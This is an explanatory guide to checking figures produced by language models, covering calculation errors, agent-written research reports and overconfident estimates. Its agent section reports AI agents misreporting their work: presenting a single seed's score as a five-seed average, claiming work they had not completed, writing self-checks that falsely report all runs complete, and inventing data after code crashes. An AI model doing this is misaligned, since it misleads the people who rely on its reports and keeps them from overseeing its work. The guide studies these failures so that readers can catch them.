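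Programs that people have written and checked can do better still. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had hand-written calculators for 22 of the formulas, and with the right inputs these were correct on all 440 cases they covered. For a weekly calculation, a tested spreadsheet is better than having a model write new code each time.

### The leading models in late 2026

The strongest models now make few errors even in hard calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The models could search the web and run code. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21.

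The researchers initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. They then checked with the experts who had set those problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once these were corrected, GPT-6 Astra's answers were right. So when a leading model disagrees with a human reference answer, the reference needs checking too.

Most of the remaining errors were in choosing what to calculate. For one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data specified in the question. Gemini and GLM used five-dimensional formulas for a four-dimensional problem. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

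Results in medicine are similar. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that hospital physicists do, such as working out the settings of a radiotherapy machine. Scores ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, and the four best models scored at least 99 per cent. Those four models gave nine answers that were marked wrong. Five contained real errors, including three in which a misplaced decimal point made the reported radiation dose ten times too large or too small. The other four answers followed an official report on points that the test had misstated or left open.

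Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was not among the best four, repeatedly left out a correction for distance. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, so a machine calibrated at one distance needs this correction when it treats at another. The model omitted it in 19 of 20 calculations of one kind, and in 14 of 20 when set to reason harder. In one example the omission changes the machine's setting by 3 per cent, which is too little to look odd but more than the 1 per cent the test allows.

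### What running code leaves unsolved

The computer executes whatever the model wrote. Each calculation below could come from a program that runs without an error message:

| Mistake | What the program works out | Printed result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (23.22 − 25.64) ÷ 25.64 | −9.44% |
| Input copied wrongly | (23.22 − 26.54) ÷ 26.54 | −12.51% |
| Subtraction reversed | (25.64 − 23.22) ÷ 25.64 | +9.44% |
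| Wrong denominator | (23.22 − 25.64) ÷ 23.22 | −10.42% |
| Billions mixed with millions | (23.22 − 25,640) ÷ 25,640 | −99.91% |
| Wrong period | (23.22 − 25.64) ÷ 25.64 | −9.44% |

In the last row, $25.64 billion is the previous quarter's revenue, but the question was about the change from the same quarter a year earlier. The program is identical to the correct one, so nobody could find the error by reading the code.

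**Inputs.** Rajpurohit and colleagues built an assistant in which Python calculates every figure and a checker rejects any number that Python didn't produce. When asked about NVIDIA's latest quarter, the assistant reported revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6 per cent from $6.60 billion. Python calculated the percentage correctly and the checker passed it, but the revenues were sample data for AMD.

**Formula.** In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, a program had to convert 162.935 mg of the steroid hydrocortisone into an equivalent dose of dexamethasone. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program applied the cortisone rule and returned the wrong dose, 4.89 mg. Of the system's 146 wrong answers, 66 came from faulty programs like this one and 80 from wrong inputs.

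The reference answer in that case, 6.029 mg, also looks slightly off. Doctors usually treat 20 mg of hydrocortisone as equivalent to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a factor of 0.0375, which gives 6.11 mg. Rounding the factor to 0.037 first gives 6.029 mg. Krohn-Grimberghe lists early rounding in the steroid conversion among more than 20 errors in the test's own calculators. Another error, a misspelling of "liver disease", took points away from every patient with that condition.

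Such errors are a reason to distrust older scores on this test. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found the reference answers doubtful in 279 of the original 1,047 cases. The three studies of medical formulas described here used a corrected version.

A formula can also be out of date. Medicine has replaced several standard equations, including one for kidney function, and a model may recall the wrong version for the question.

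**Units.** Even when Ocampo Osorio and colleagues supplied the formula and inputs, models still made errors by inventing unnecessary unit conversions. Models also commonly omit the scale, such as by writing "$150" for "$150 million". Without such errors, Llama 3.3's accuracy on the larger set in the *FAITH* study would have risen from 37 to 58 per cent.

A calculation can look correct and still contain a unit error. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked free chatbots in mid-2025 for an antibiotic dose for a 10 kg child on a blood-filtering machine. One of Claude's replies worked through several equations correctly and recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, but converted this to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7, from dividing the daily dose by 10 kg and 24 hours. The daily dose was also at most half of what the specialists had agreed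 on.

**Denominator.** Marrowby's operating profit was 7.25 per cent of revenue in 2024 and 7.52 per cent in 2025. The margin rose by 0.27 percentage points, or 3.7 per cent of its earlier value. Both figures are correct, but "the margin grew 3.7 per cent" makes the improvement sound much larger. A program can't determine which figure the reader will think is meant.

A model with access to a computer may not use it. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) gave 23 models access to patient databases and medical calculators but described the tasks vaguely, as a busy doctor might. Some models tended to avoid the tools, and Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, got only 34 per cent of the calculations right. Most chat programs let the user view any code the model ran and its output. If there is no code to view, the figure probably came from the model's own arithmetic, regardless of any claim in the reply.

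### Checking a calculation

It is best to start with the errors that a recalculation would repeat. For Marrowby's growth of 6.7 per cent, the investor can go in this order:

1. **Compare the inputs with the source.** The report should give revenue of 412 for 2025 and 386 for 2024, for the same group of companies and for periods of equal length.
2. **Say the formula in words.** Here it is "the change in revenue, divided by the earlier revenue". If the model has not stated its formula, ask for it, and look up any formula that isn't obvious. In code, check which figure comes after the division sign.
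3. **Follow the units.** Both revenues are in millions of pounds, so the units cancel and leave a percentage. For a dose, write out every unit, including "per kilogram" and "per hour".
4. **Estimate the size and the sign.** Revenue rose, so the answer is positive. Ten per cent of 386 is about 39, and the rise of 26 is two-thirds of that, so growth should be a little under 7 per cent.
5. **Run the calculation again.** A pocket calculator gives 26 ÷ 386 = 0.067.

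The rough estimate takes a few seconds and would have caught Mistral-7B's +6.83 per cent, because a fall in revenue can't produce a positive change. It also catches most tenfold errors. But it would miss the wrong denominator that turns −9.44 into −10.42 and the 3 per cent error in the radiotherapy setting. Only someone who knows the right formula is likely to catch those.

Running the calculation again catches arithmetic errors. If the investor asks the same model to repeat it, a different answer is a useful warning. When Hambrick and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question three times, the highest daily dose was on average 469 per cent above the lowest. Matching answers are much less informative, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 would probably have left out the same correction again.

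If a calculation is too long to redo by hand, having a different model do it from scratch is probably safer than asking a model whether the first answer is right. Nusrat showed models 20 results that lacked the distance correction. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted six of them, although it had applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. Models can also report errors that don't exist. When Panda asked fourteen models to look for errors in company accounts, nine reported an error in at least 95 per cent of the accounts that had none.

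## Results reported by an agent that ran the analysis

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can write code, run it, read the output and choose its next step. Suppose Marrowby's investor asks one to build a program that predicts which food producers will cut their dividends. The agent works overnight and delivers a report containing this table, captioned "Averages over five seeds":

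| | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Older method | 82.0 |
| New method | 84.2 |

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. Results vary between seeds, so researchers usually repeat a run with several seeds and report the average. The agent did run the new method five times. The runs scored 81.1, 79.8, 84.2, 80.6 and 81.3 per cent, which average 81.4. The 84.2 is a real result, but it comes from the third seed alone. On average, the new method is 0.6 points worse than the older one, not 2.2 points better.

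When an agent reports results from an analysis it ran, the source is a folder of result files that the agent created, often with thousands of entries. Most readers see only the text, whereas an investor given a figure from an annual report can open the report and check it.

### An audit of 135 papers

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine leading agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Researchers who wrote the original papers, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the directions. The instructions required every number in a follow-up to trace to an entry in the logs. A judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked each follow-up, its code and its logs four times against a list of conditions.

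Only 21 of the 135 papers met every integrity condition. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six agents had none. Among the 114 failures, 90 papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. (Many papers failed in more than one way.)

A paper failed if it missed a single condition. If meeting 90 per cent of the conditions had been enough, 31 papers would have passed, but still none from the other six agents.

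Some agents did check their work, but badly. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It based its completion check on the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs were missing. The agent relied on that result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient self-checks in 58 of the 64 work records they read.

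### Real numbers in the wrong place

An audit verdict records that a paper failed, but not whether the agent invented its numbers or mixed them up. To try to separate the two, Alfaqeeh and colleagues first went through each condition in all 540 released judgments, four per paper. Papers failed the conditions on matching the code 52 per cent of the time, those on tracing numbers 38 per cent, and those against typing in results by hand only 1 per cent. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten seeds where the agent had run nine.

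They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files give this value for the result described | 158 |
| The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| The value does not support the claim anywhere in the files | 6 |
| The number is a setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

So 53 results lacked support, and the values of 47 of them were in the files. After correcting for the way they chose the sample, the researchers put that share at 81 per cent, or about four in five. Some examples:

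| What the paper reports | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result for the baseline |
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from another run |
| An average over three seeds | The result for one seed |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A line recording how long a step took |

The third example is the mistake in the dividend report. The last example shows a weakness in the labels, because the agent probably did not take its multiplier from a timer. The label only means that the same value occurs elsewhere, and in files this large almost any value does. When the researchers changed reported numbers by seven units in the last digit, 88 per cent of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

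An invented number would therefore usually get the same label as a misattributed one, so four in five is closer to an upper limit on misattribution than an estimate of it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few matches came from unrelated lines, and cases such as the baseline's fidelity do look like misattributions. They don't call the six missing values invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from earlier research.

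Earlier agents did invent results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported fabricated or invalid results in 80 per cent of cases. This often-repeated figure refers to eight of ten machine-learning tasks that the coding agent Claude Code carried out with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. When its code crashed, the agent tended to make up data and report results from it, even when explicitly told not to. In the 2026 audit, the judge found hard-coded results presented as computed in only two of 135 papers. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but outright invention seems to have become rarer.

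### Why searching for the number fails

The obvious test, searching the agent's files for the reported value, accepts correct numbers but also most unsupported ones. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples, it accepted 87 per cent and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. For example, one paper gave a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries in the files, and the entry whose label fitted best was a configuration setting rather than a result.

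As with a quotation from an annual report, the label attached to the number matters as much as the digits. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares labels. It uses no language model and works like this:

1. It collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, percentage sign or exponent, along with the words around them. In a table, these words come from the row label, column heading and caption.
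2. It lists the numbers in the agent's result files with their labels and file names. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number that the agent typed is not evidence of a result.
3. It finds the entries that round to the reported value, leaving out bulk data.
4. It scores each of these entries by the words it shares with the paper and keeps the best score.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values made by moving the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last digit.
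6. It certifies the number if the score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score is:

score = shared words ÷ (√(different words in the two contexts together) × √(words in the paper's context))

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. A result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and that entry scored 0.38. The decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, all scored lower, so the checker certified the number. The best entry for 0.1000 scored 0.11, and that number narrowly missed certification.

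The word comparison catches real values attached to the wrong result, and the decoy test catches values that match a plausible label by luck. Adding the decoys cut the checker's rate of certifying deliberately wrong values from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent.

### What a certificate is worth

The checker certified 85 of the labelled results, and the human annotators had traced 78 of those (92 per cent). On papers that the researchers drew after they had finalised the rules, it was right on 27 of 29. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven.

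Because the checker is this cautious, it certifies only about 23 per cent of the results in a paper. Most of the rest are fine, since the annotators had traced 57 per cent of them in one sample and 72 per cent in the other. A result marked "not verified" is therefore worth checking further, but it is more likely to be correct than false.

The checker can miss correct numbers when a sentence reports several results, because the words about the other results lower each number's score. It can also miss them in a dense grid of similar results, where decoys match real neighbouring results with nearly identical labels. Sometimes a vaguely labelled log line outscores the correct entry.

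It can also certify a wrong number, and the dividend report shows how. Suppose the agent saved the third run in a folder called "new_method", in a file called "seed_3", under the label "test_accuracy". The paper's context has seven words (new, method, test, accuracy, averages, five, seeds) and the entry has six (new, method, seed, 3, test, accuracy). They share four, and there are nine different words in all:

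4 ÷ (√9 × √7) = 0.50

That is well above 0.12. The decoys run from 83.2 to 85.2, and none of the other four runs falls in that range, so the checker would certify 84.2 as the average. It compares only entries that contain the reported value, so it never checks the entry for the true average, 81.4, even if that entry has a better label. Averaging the five runs by hand takes a minute and exposes the error.

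A correct certificate connects a number to a recorded result, but it doesn't show how good the experiment was. If an agent's program generates made-up data after a crash, as in *MLR-Bench*, the files will contain the results, and the checker can certify them.

### How far the pass rate depends on the judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the 135 papers on the same conditions. It passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. The two judges gave the same mark on about 82 per cent of individual conditions. But a paper has to meet every condition to pass, so a few more lenient marks can double the number of passes.

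Each judge was made by a company whose agents were in the test. The second judge, made by Anthropic, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though with 30 papers this could be chance. Both judges found OpenAI's agents cleanest, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models, so the ranking of these groups is better supported than any pass rate, including 21 out of 135.

A model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same paper. In a test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 45 of 52 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 36. Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists who had proposed the directions to assess some of the papers. The automated grading matched all 41 of their judgments on whether a paper had met its goal. This supports the grading of goals but doesn't validate the integrity verdicts, because nobody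 asked the scientists to trace numbers to the logs.

In *MLR-Bench*, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two research systems. Both systems wrote papers on the same ten tasks, and two models scored the papers out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the first system an average of 5.0 and the second 2.2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the first 3.5 and the second 5.7.

A judge may also look at too few numbers. For each paper, the official judge applied only about 2.4 conditions on tracing numbers, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on 99 of the papers, and it certified 63 per cent of Sol's numbers but only 14 per cent of Opus 5.5's. They hypothesize that Opus 5.5 gets its headline numbers right and is less careful with the others.

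The checker's figures also need caution. It certified 76 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, but only between 8 and 17 per cent for each of the seven agents from outside OpenAI. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are. But the checker finds only about a third of traceable numbers on average, so it must have done much better than that on Astra's files. Clearer labels in those files probably explain part of the gap.

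### Agents that check other agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. In both projects, a supervising agent could delegate work to subagents, other copies of the model with their own tasks. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The supervisor, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five, and none reached the final drafts.

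The original authors rejected both papers for weak research, but the researchers who read the logs and code found no misrepresented results in them. The model was Claude Opus 4.8, which failed the integrity audit in *Into the Unknown* on all 15 of its papers. The instruction to double-check may explain some of the difference, and the standard may too, since Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation rather than applying a list of conditions that a paper could fail on one detail. There were only two papers and no comparison run without the instruction, so nobody can say how much it helped. The five cases also include only those that somebody noticed.

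Other researchers are building separate auditors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that records provenance as it works, so that audit agents can trace its claims. Its developers used these agents to detect forbidden downloads, among other things. The tool in *Beyond the Text* (2026) compares a paper's claims with its code and runs the code, which can reveal problems that are not apparent from reading the files.

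### Asking which run a number came from

Someone who commissions an analysis can make it much easier to check by asking for the records at the start. The investor might add this to the request:

The agent should save the result of every run with a clear label and use a script to copy numbers from the result files into the report. For each number, the report should list the file, the label, the runs it covers, and whether it is a single result, an average or a standard deviation.

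Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from files instead of retyping them would remove most of the misattribution they saw. Nobody has tested this. A script can still read the wrong entry, such as "seed_3", but a reader could then find the mistake in the one line of code that names that entry.

The investor should start with the numbers that would change the decision, here the 84.2 and the 82.0. For each, the investor can open the file, confirm that the label describes the same method and measure, and recalculate any average from the separate runs. The older method's result needs the same checks, because a baseline from the wrong run distorts the comparison just as much. The investor can also count the runs against the original plan, because the agent's list of completed work may leave out the same runs it failed to schedule.

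Without the files, a reader can only look for results that make no sense. One reviewer for *MLR-Bench* noticed that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored close to 0.5. This check would miss the 84.2, because nothing about it looks odd.

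## Estimates and the ranges given with them

The model gave 35 per cent as the share of Marrowby's output that one supermarket chain buys. The annual report doesn't give that share or any way to calculate it. Someone in Marrowby's accounts department could look up the true figure, but the investor can't. A model can at most give an estimate, with a range to show how far off it might be.

### Asking for an estimate

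"35 per cent of output" could refer to tonnes or to pounds, to this year or last, and to one supermarket company or everything its parent owns. A better request settles these points first:

> Estimate the percentage of Marrowby's 2025 revenue that came from its largest customer. Count all companies in the customer's group as one customer. First list the factors behind the estimate, with a value and a reason for each. Then give a median and a range, with a 5 per cent chance that the true share is below the range and a 5 per cent chance that it is above.

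The model's reply might be that supermarkets account for 70 per cent of Marrowby's sales and the largest chain for 40 per cent of those. That gives a median of 28 per cent, perhaps with a range of 15 to 45. The investor can then look up the chain's share of the grocery market and replace the 40 per cent if it seems wrong.

Models can estimate the wrong quantity even when the request describes the right one carefully. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as a house price. They wanted the effect of each feature with the others held fixed, but the models tended to give its effect without accounting for the others. The two can differ a lot when features are related, as when larger houses also have more bathrooms. Much of the models' error came from this mismatch, and rewording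 the request did not fix it.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked models to estimate averages from large datasets and had to drop one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, because it misread the units. In their prompt, they also instructed models to describe their uncertainty about the average, not the spread among individuals. Someone can be fairly sure of the average salary in a trade even if individual salaries vary widely.

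The evidence that breaking an estimate into factors makes it more accurate is fairly weak. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate by rough reasoning. The study used open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off. Templates for breaking down the problem cut the error of a five-model team by about 5 per cent, which could be chance given how many variations the study tried.

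The estimates got worse when the models listed factors for a calculator to multiply. The share that was more than 100 times too high or too low rose from 52 to 67 per cent. The calculator prevented arithmetic errors, but the models had chosen the wrong factors, and multiplying several wrong factors can give a worse estimate than a single guess. So the main reason to ask for factors is that a reader can check them.

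### Asking again and averaging

If many people guess a quantity and their errors are independent and unbiased, the average is usually much better than a single guess. With 30 guesses, the average's typical error is about a fifth as large. Asking a model 30 times would help as much only if its errors were also independent and unbiased.

Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 models. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from answer to answer. For the median model, the common part made up 90.6 per cent of the variance. If ρ is that share, then N answers are worth this many independent ones:

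N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) = 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1

Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7 per cent for the median model. If the answers had been independent and unbiased, averaging them would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent.

When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own, they agreed more but did not become much more accurate. After two rounds, disagreement within teams of five had fallen by 93 per cent, while the error they shared had barely changed. Combining five different models of similar accuracy helped more, reducing error by 6.6 per cent compared with teams of copies of each model. However, no mixture beat a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model. Different models tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million.

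These were fairly small models, but Zou and Liu found similar behaviour in stronger ones. Errors in the estimated effects had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers from Gemini was no more accurate than using one. Treating the answers as independent evidence is worse, because the calculated uncertainty shrinks with every answer while the shared error stays the same size. Thirty replies close to 35 per cent would show that the model is consistent, but they would be weak evidence of the true figure for Marrowby.

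### What an estimate is worth

A poor estimate can still be better than nothing. Renda and colleagues compared models' estimates with small samples of real data. They chose 178 averages, such as the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. Most combine conditions picked at random, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Each model had to give a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of an average, before seeing any data.

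Across six models, a prior was worth about five random records from the dataset. The value varied by subject, as these results for OpenAI's o4-mini show:

| Subject | Model closer than the average of 5 records (%) | Model closer than the average of 30 records (%) | 30 records plus the prior closer than 30 records alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and salaries | 37.0 | 8.7 | 70.5 |
| Company funding | 50.8 | 50.8 | 81.6 |
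| Health | 74.3 | 37.8 | 50.4 |

Five job advertisements usually gave a better estimate of salaries than the model did. For company funding, even 30 records did no better than the model, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes small samples unreliable. In two of the three subjects, adding the model's prior to 30 records usually improved the estimate. Changing the temperature (a sampling setting), the system prompt or how the model was asked made no important difference.

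Using a language model's estimates as a prior can also make predictions worse. On 18 further problems, Zou and Liu found that centring a statistical model on these estimates improved predictions on six and worsened them on four. The harm was smaller when the data, rather than the language model's stated confidence, determined how much weight the estimates got.

For Marrowby, the investor could look up the largest customer's share at five similar food producers. That would probably be at least as informative as the model's estimate, and the spread among the five would give a rough range. (Renda and colleagues tested averages, and a single company can differ more from its peers.)

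### Intervals that miss

A model asked for a range will give one, but it usually overstates the probability that the range contains the true value. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built the FermiEval test from Science Olympiad questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). On its 500 test questions, intervals labelled 99 per cent contained the right power of ten only about 65 per cent of the time, averaged over several models.

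Asking for more certainty did not help. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Probability requested (%) | Coverage of the intervals it wrote (%) | Coverage the slice hypothesis predicts (%) | Coverage of intervals built from token probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 63 | 59 | 85 |
| 95 | 59 | 62 | 89 |
| 99 | 64 | 64 | 90 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that this curve is flat because the model infers a full distribution of possible answers but, each time it replies, treats one slice of that distribution as the whole. When asked for a 99 per cent interval, it gives one that covers 99 per cent of the slice. If the slice holds 65 per cent of the probability, the interval covers 0.99 × 0.65, or about 64 per cent, of the full distribution, and asking for a higher confidence level can never raise coverage above 65 per cent.

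The predictions in the table use that 65 per cent slice and come fairly close. But a model that wrote much the same interval regardless of the percentage would also produce a flat curve, so the fit is weak support. For the intervals in the last column, the researchers read the probabilities that the model gave to different powers of ten as the start of its answer, and added up the most likely ones until the total reached the target. These probabilities evidently reflected more uncertainty than the model's written intervals did.

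The hypothesis also implies that one remedy is to ask many times and combine one of the lowest lower bounds with one of the highest upper bounds. This works only if the full distribution is sound, and the errors that repeated answers share are a reason to doubt that it is.

FermiEval tested small, cheap models of the time, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the 65 per cent figure and the flat curve may not apply to current models. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that, in tests on future quantities, 2026 models did widen their intervals when asked for more certainty, but not enough.

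Recent models are still overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for statistics on health, personality and jobs. The models' 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 10 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning widened the intervals but did not consistently make them contain the true value more often. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests how well models analyse data, GPT-6 Astra's 95 per cent intervals for the size of an effect contained the true value 46 per cent of the time.

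A wide interval can also miss the true value because it is in the wrong place. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms for inferring cause and effect from data would perform on 13 datasets. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times per dataset to get its true average score. The models' ranges contained that average 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent for random ranges. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better than random, at 39.4 per cent.

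The comparison with random ranges is unduly harsh. A range with two random ends covers a third of the scale on average, so it contains many true values simply because it is wide. Only one of the three prompts asked for a 95 per cent range, and the researchers averaged the replies to all three. Still, a range that contains the answer one time in six is of little use for choosing an algorithm. On artificial datasets, which the models could not have read about, coverage fell from 20 per cent for the smallest to 6 per cent for the largest.

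### Scoring an interval

Coverage alone rewards absurdly wide intervals. The interval score also charges for width. For an interval from L to U with a stated probability of 1 − α:

score = (U − L) + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the interval to the true value

The distance is zero if the true value lies inside, and lower scores are better. For a 90 per cent interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20:

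| Interval | Score if the truth is 6 | Score if the truth is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 2 + 20 × 1 = 22 | 2 |
| 1 to 7 | 6 | 6 |

The narrow interval scores better when it contains the true value and much worse when it doesn't. The score is called "proper" because a forecaster can't improve the expected result by exaggerating or hiding doubt. Raising the upper end of the interval by one small step adds one step to the penalty for width, but it removes up to 20 steps of penalty whenever the true value lies above the interval. The change improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The best interval therefore leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true value lies above it and, by the same argument, a 5 per cent chance that it lies below.

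For a 99 per cent interval, each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds 200 to the score, so overconfidence is penalised heavily. On FermiEval, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average score was 31 for its 90 per cent intervals and 322 for its 99 per cent intervals.

Scores for quantities of very different sizes don't average well, because an interval in billions would dominate one in percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take the logarithm of both ends of the interval and of the true value before scoring. A miss by a factor of two then carries the same penalty for a small company's revenue as for a large one's. A single score depends heavily on luck, so the measure is most useful for comparing models, or ways of asking, over many questions.

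### Widening intervals with known answers

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, one can measure by how much and widen them. Conformal adjustment does this using calibration questions, which resemble the one of interest but have known answers. Suppose the investor finds 19 food producers whose largest customer's share is known and wants 90 per cent intervals:

1. Ask the model for an interval for each of the 19 companies, with the same wording.
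2. Calculate each miss, which is how far the true share lies outside the interval. If the share lies inside, the miss is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer end. For an interval of 15 to 45, a true share of 50 gives a miss of 5 and a true share of 40 gives −5.
3. Put the misses in order and take number (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, counting from the smallest.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

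If the 18th smallest miss is 9 percentage points, Marrowby's interval of 15 to 45 per cent becomes 6 to 54.

The method assumes that the 20 questions, including the one about Marrowby, are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. Marrowby's miss is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the misses are ranked by size. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the other misses, in which case the widened interval contains the true share. This holds even if the model's estimates are inaccurate and its original intervals misstate its uncertainty.

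On FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the target for every model. It also reduced the average interval score by 25 per cent at the 90 per cent level and by 59 per cent at the 99 per cent level, because the misses had added far more to the score than the extra width did.

**When the new question is different.** The 19 misses don't indicate how far off the model would be on, say, staff turnover at a software company. The adjusted interval may be too narrow even for Marrowby. The investor can calibrate only on companies whose shares are known, and the model may reproduce some of those shares from its training text. Its misses on them would then be smaller than its miss on Marrowby.

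*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measures the effect of such differences in models that predict the results of actions. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so 95.3 per cent of the time when the test cases resembled the calibration cases. As the test cases became less similar in three steps, coverage fell to 89.5, 81.3 and then 70.9 per cent. Giving more weight to the calibration cases most like the new ones restored coverage to about 96 per cent. At the last step, however, this weighting made 500 calibration cases only as informative as about 73. The weighting also requires knowing how the new cases differ, which the investor may not know.

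Hobor and colleagues widened each interval in proportion to its original width, because their questions had such different scales. They report that the intervals needed to be two to five times as wide. But their formula places each end of the new interval two to five original widths from the estimate, which makes the interval four to ten times as wide. With a multiplier of two, a range of 30 to 40 per cent around an estimate of 35 would become 15 to 55. With a multiplier of five, it would run from below zero to 85, which is so wide that it is of little use.

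The method needs at least 9 calibration questions for a 90 per cent target, 19 for 95 per cent and 99 for 99 per cent. With fewer, the miss needed in step 3 would be beyond the end of the list. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions for their 95 per cent intervals, fewer than the 19 needed for the guarantee. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. With 19 questions and a 90 per cent target, about one set in twelve gives intervals whose true coverage is below 80 per cent.

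### Reading a distribution from the activations

Someone with access to a model's activations can estimate its range of answers without asking the model for a range. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* tests this mainly on Llama-2-7B, an old model that writes one digit per token. The researchers gave it sequences of numbers and collected 100 of its answers for the next value in each sequence. They trained probes to predict the median and spread of those answers from the activations just before the first digit.

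The probes identified the right power of ten more than 90 per cent of the time, and their 90 per cent intervals contained about 91 per cent of the model's answers. One reading of the activations predicted the actual next value as well as the average of 20 to 25 written answers did. So most of the information about the number, and about the model's uncertainty, is already in the activations before the model writes any digits.

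These intervals describe the range of answers the model would write, not the range likely to contain the true value. The Fermi results show how large that difference can be. If 91 per cent of the variance in a model's errors is common to all its answers, the errors follow a bell curve, and there is no overall bias, then the middle 90 per cent of the model's answers will contain the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. A probe that predicted the spread of those answers perfectly would give intervals that are too narrow by the same amount.

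The probes also work less well on data unlike their training data, and each model needs its own probes. Their 90 per cent intervals covered 88.5 per cent of the model's answers on real data similar to the training data, and 82.1 per cent on datasets left out of training. When probes were trained only on artificial sequences, their intervals covered 67.7 per cent of answers on real ones.

### Scores that depend on the model

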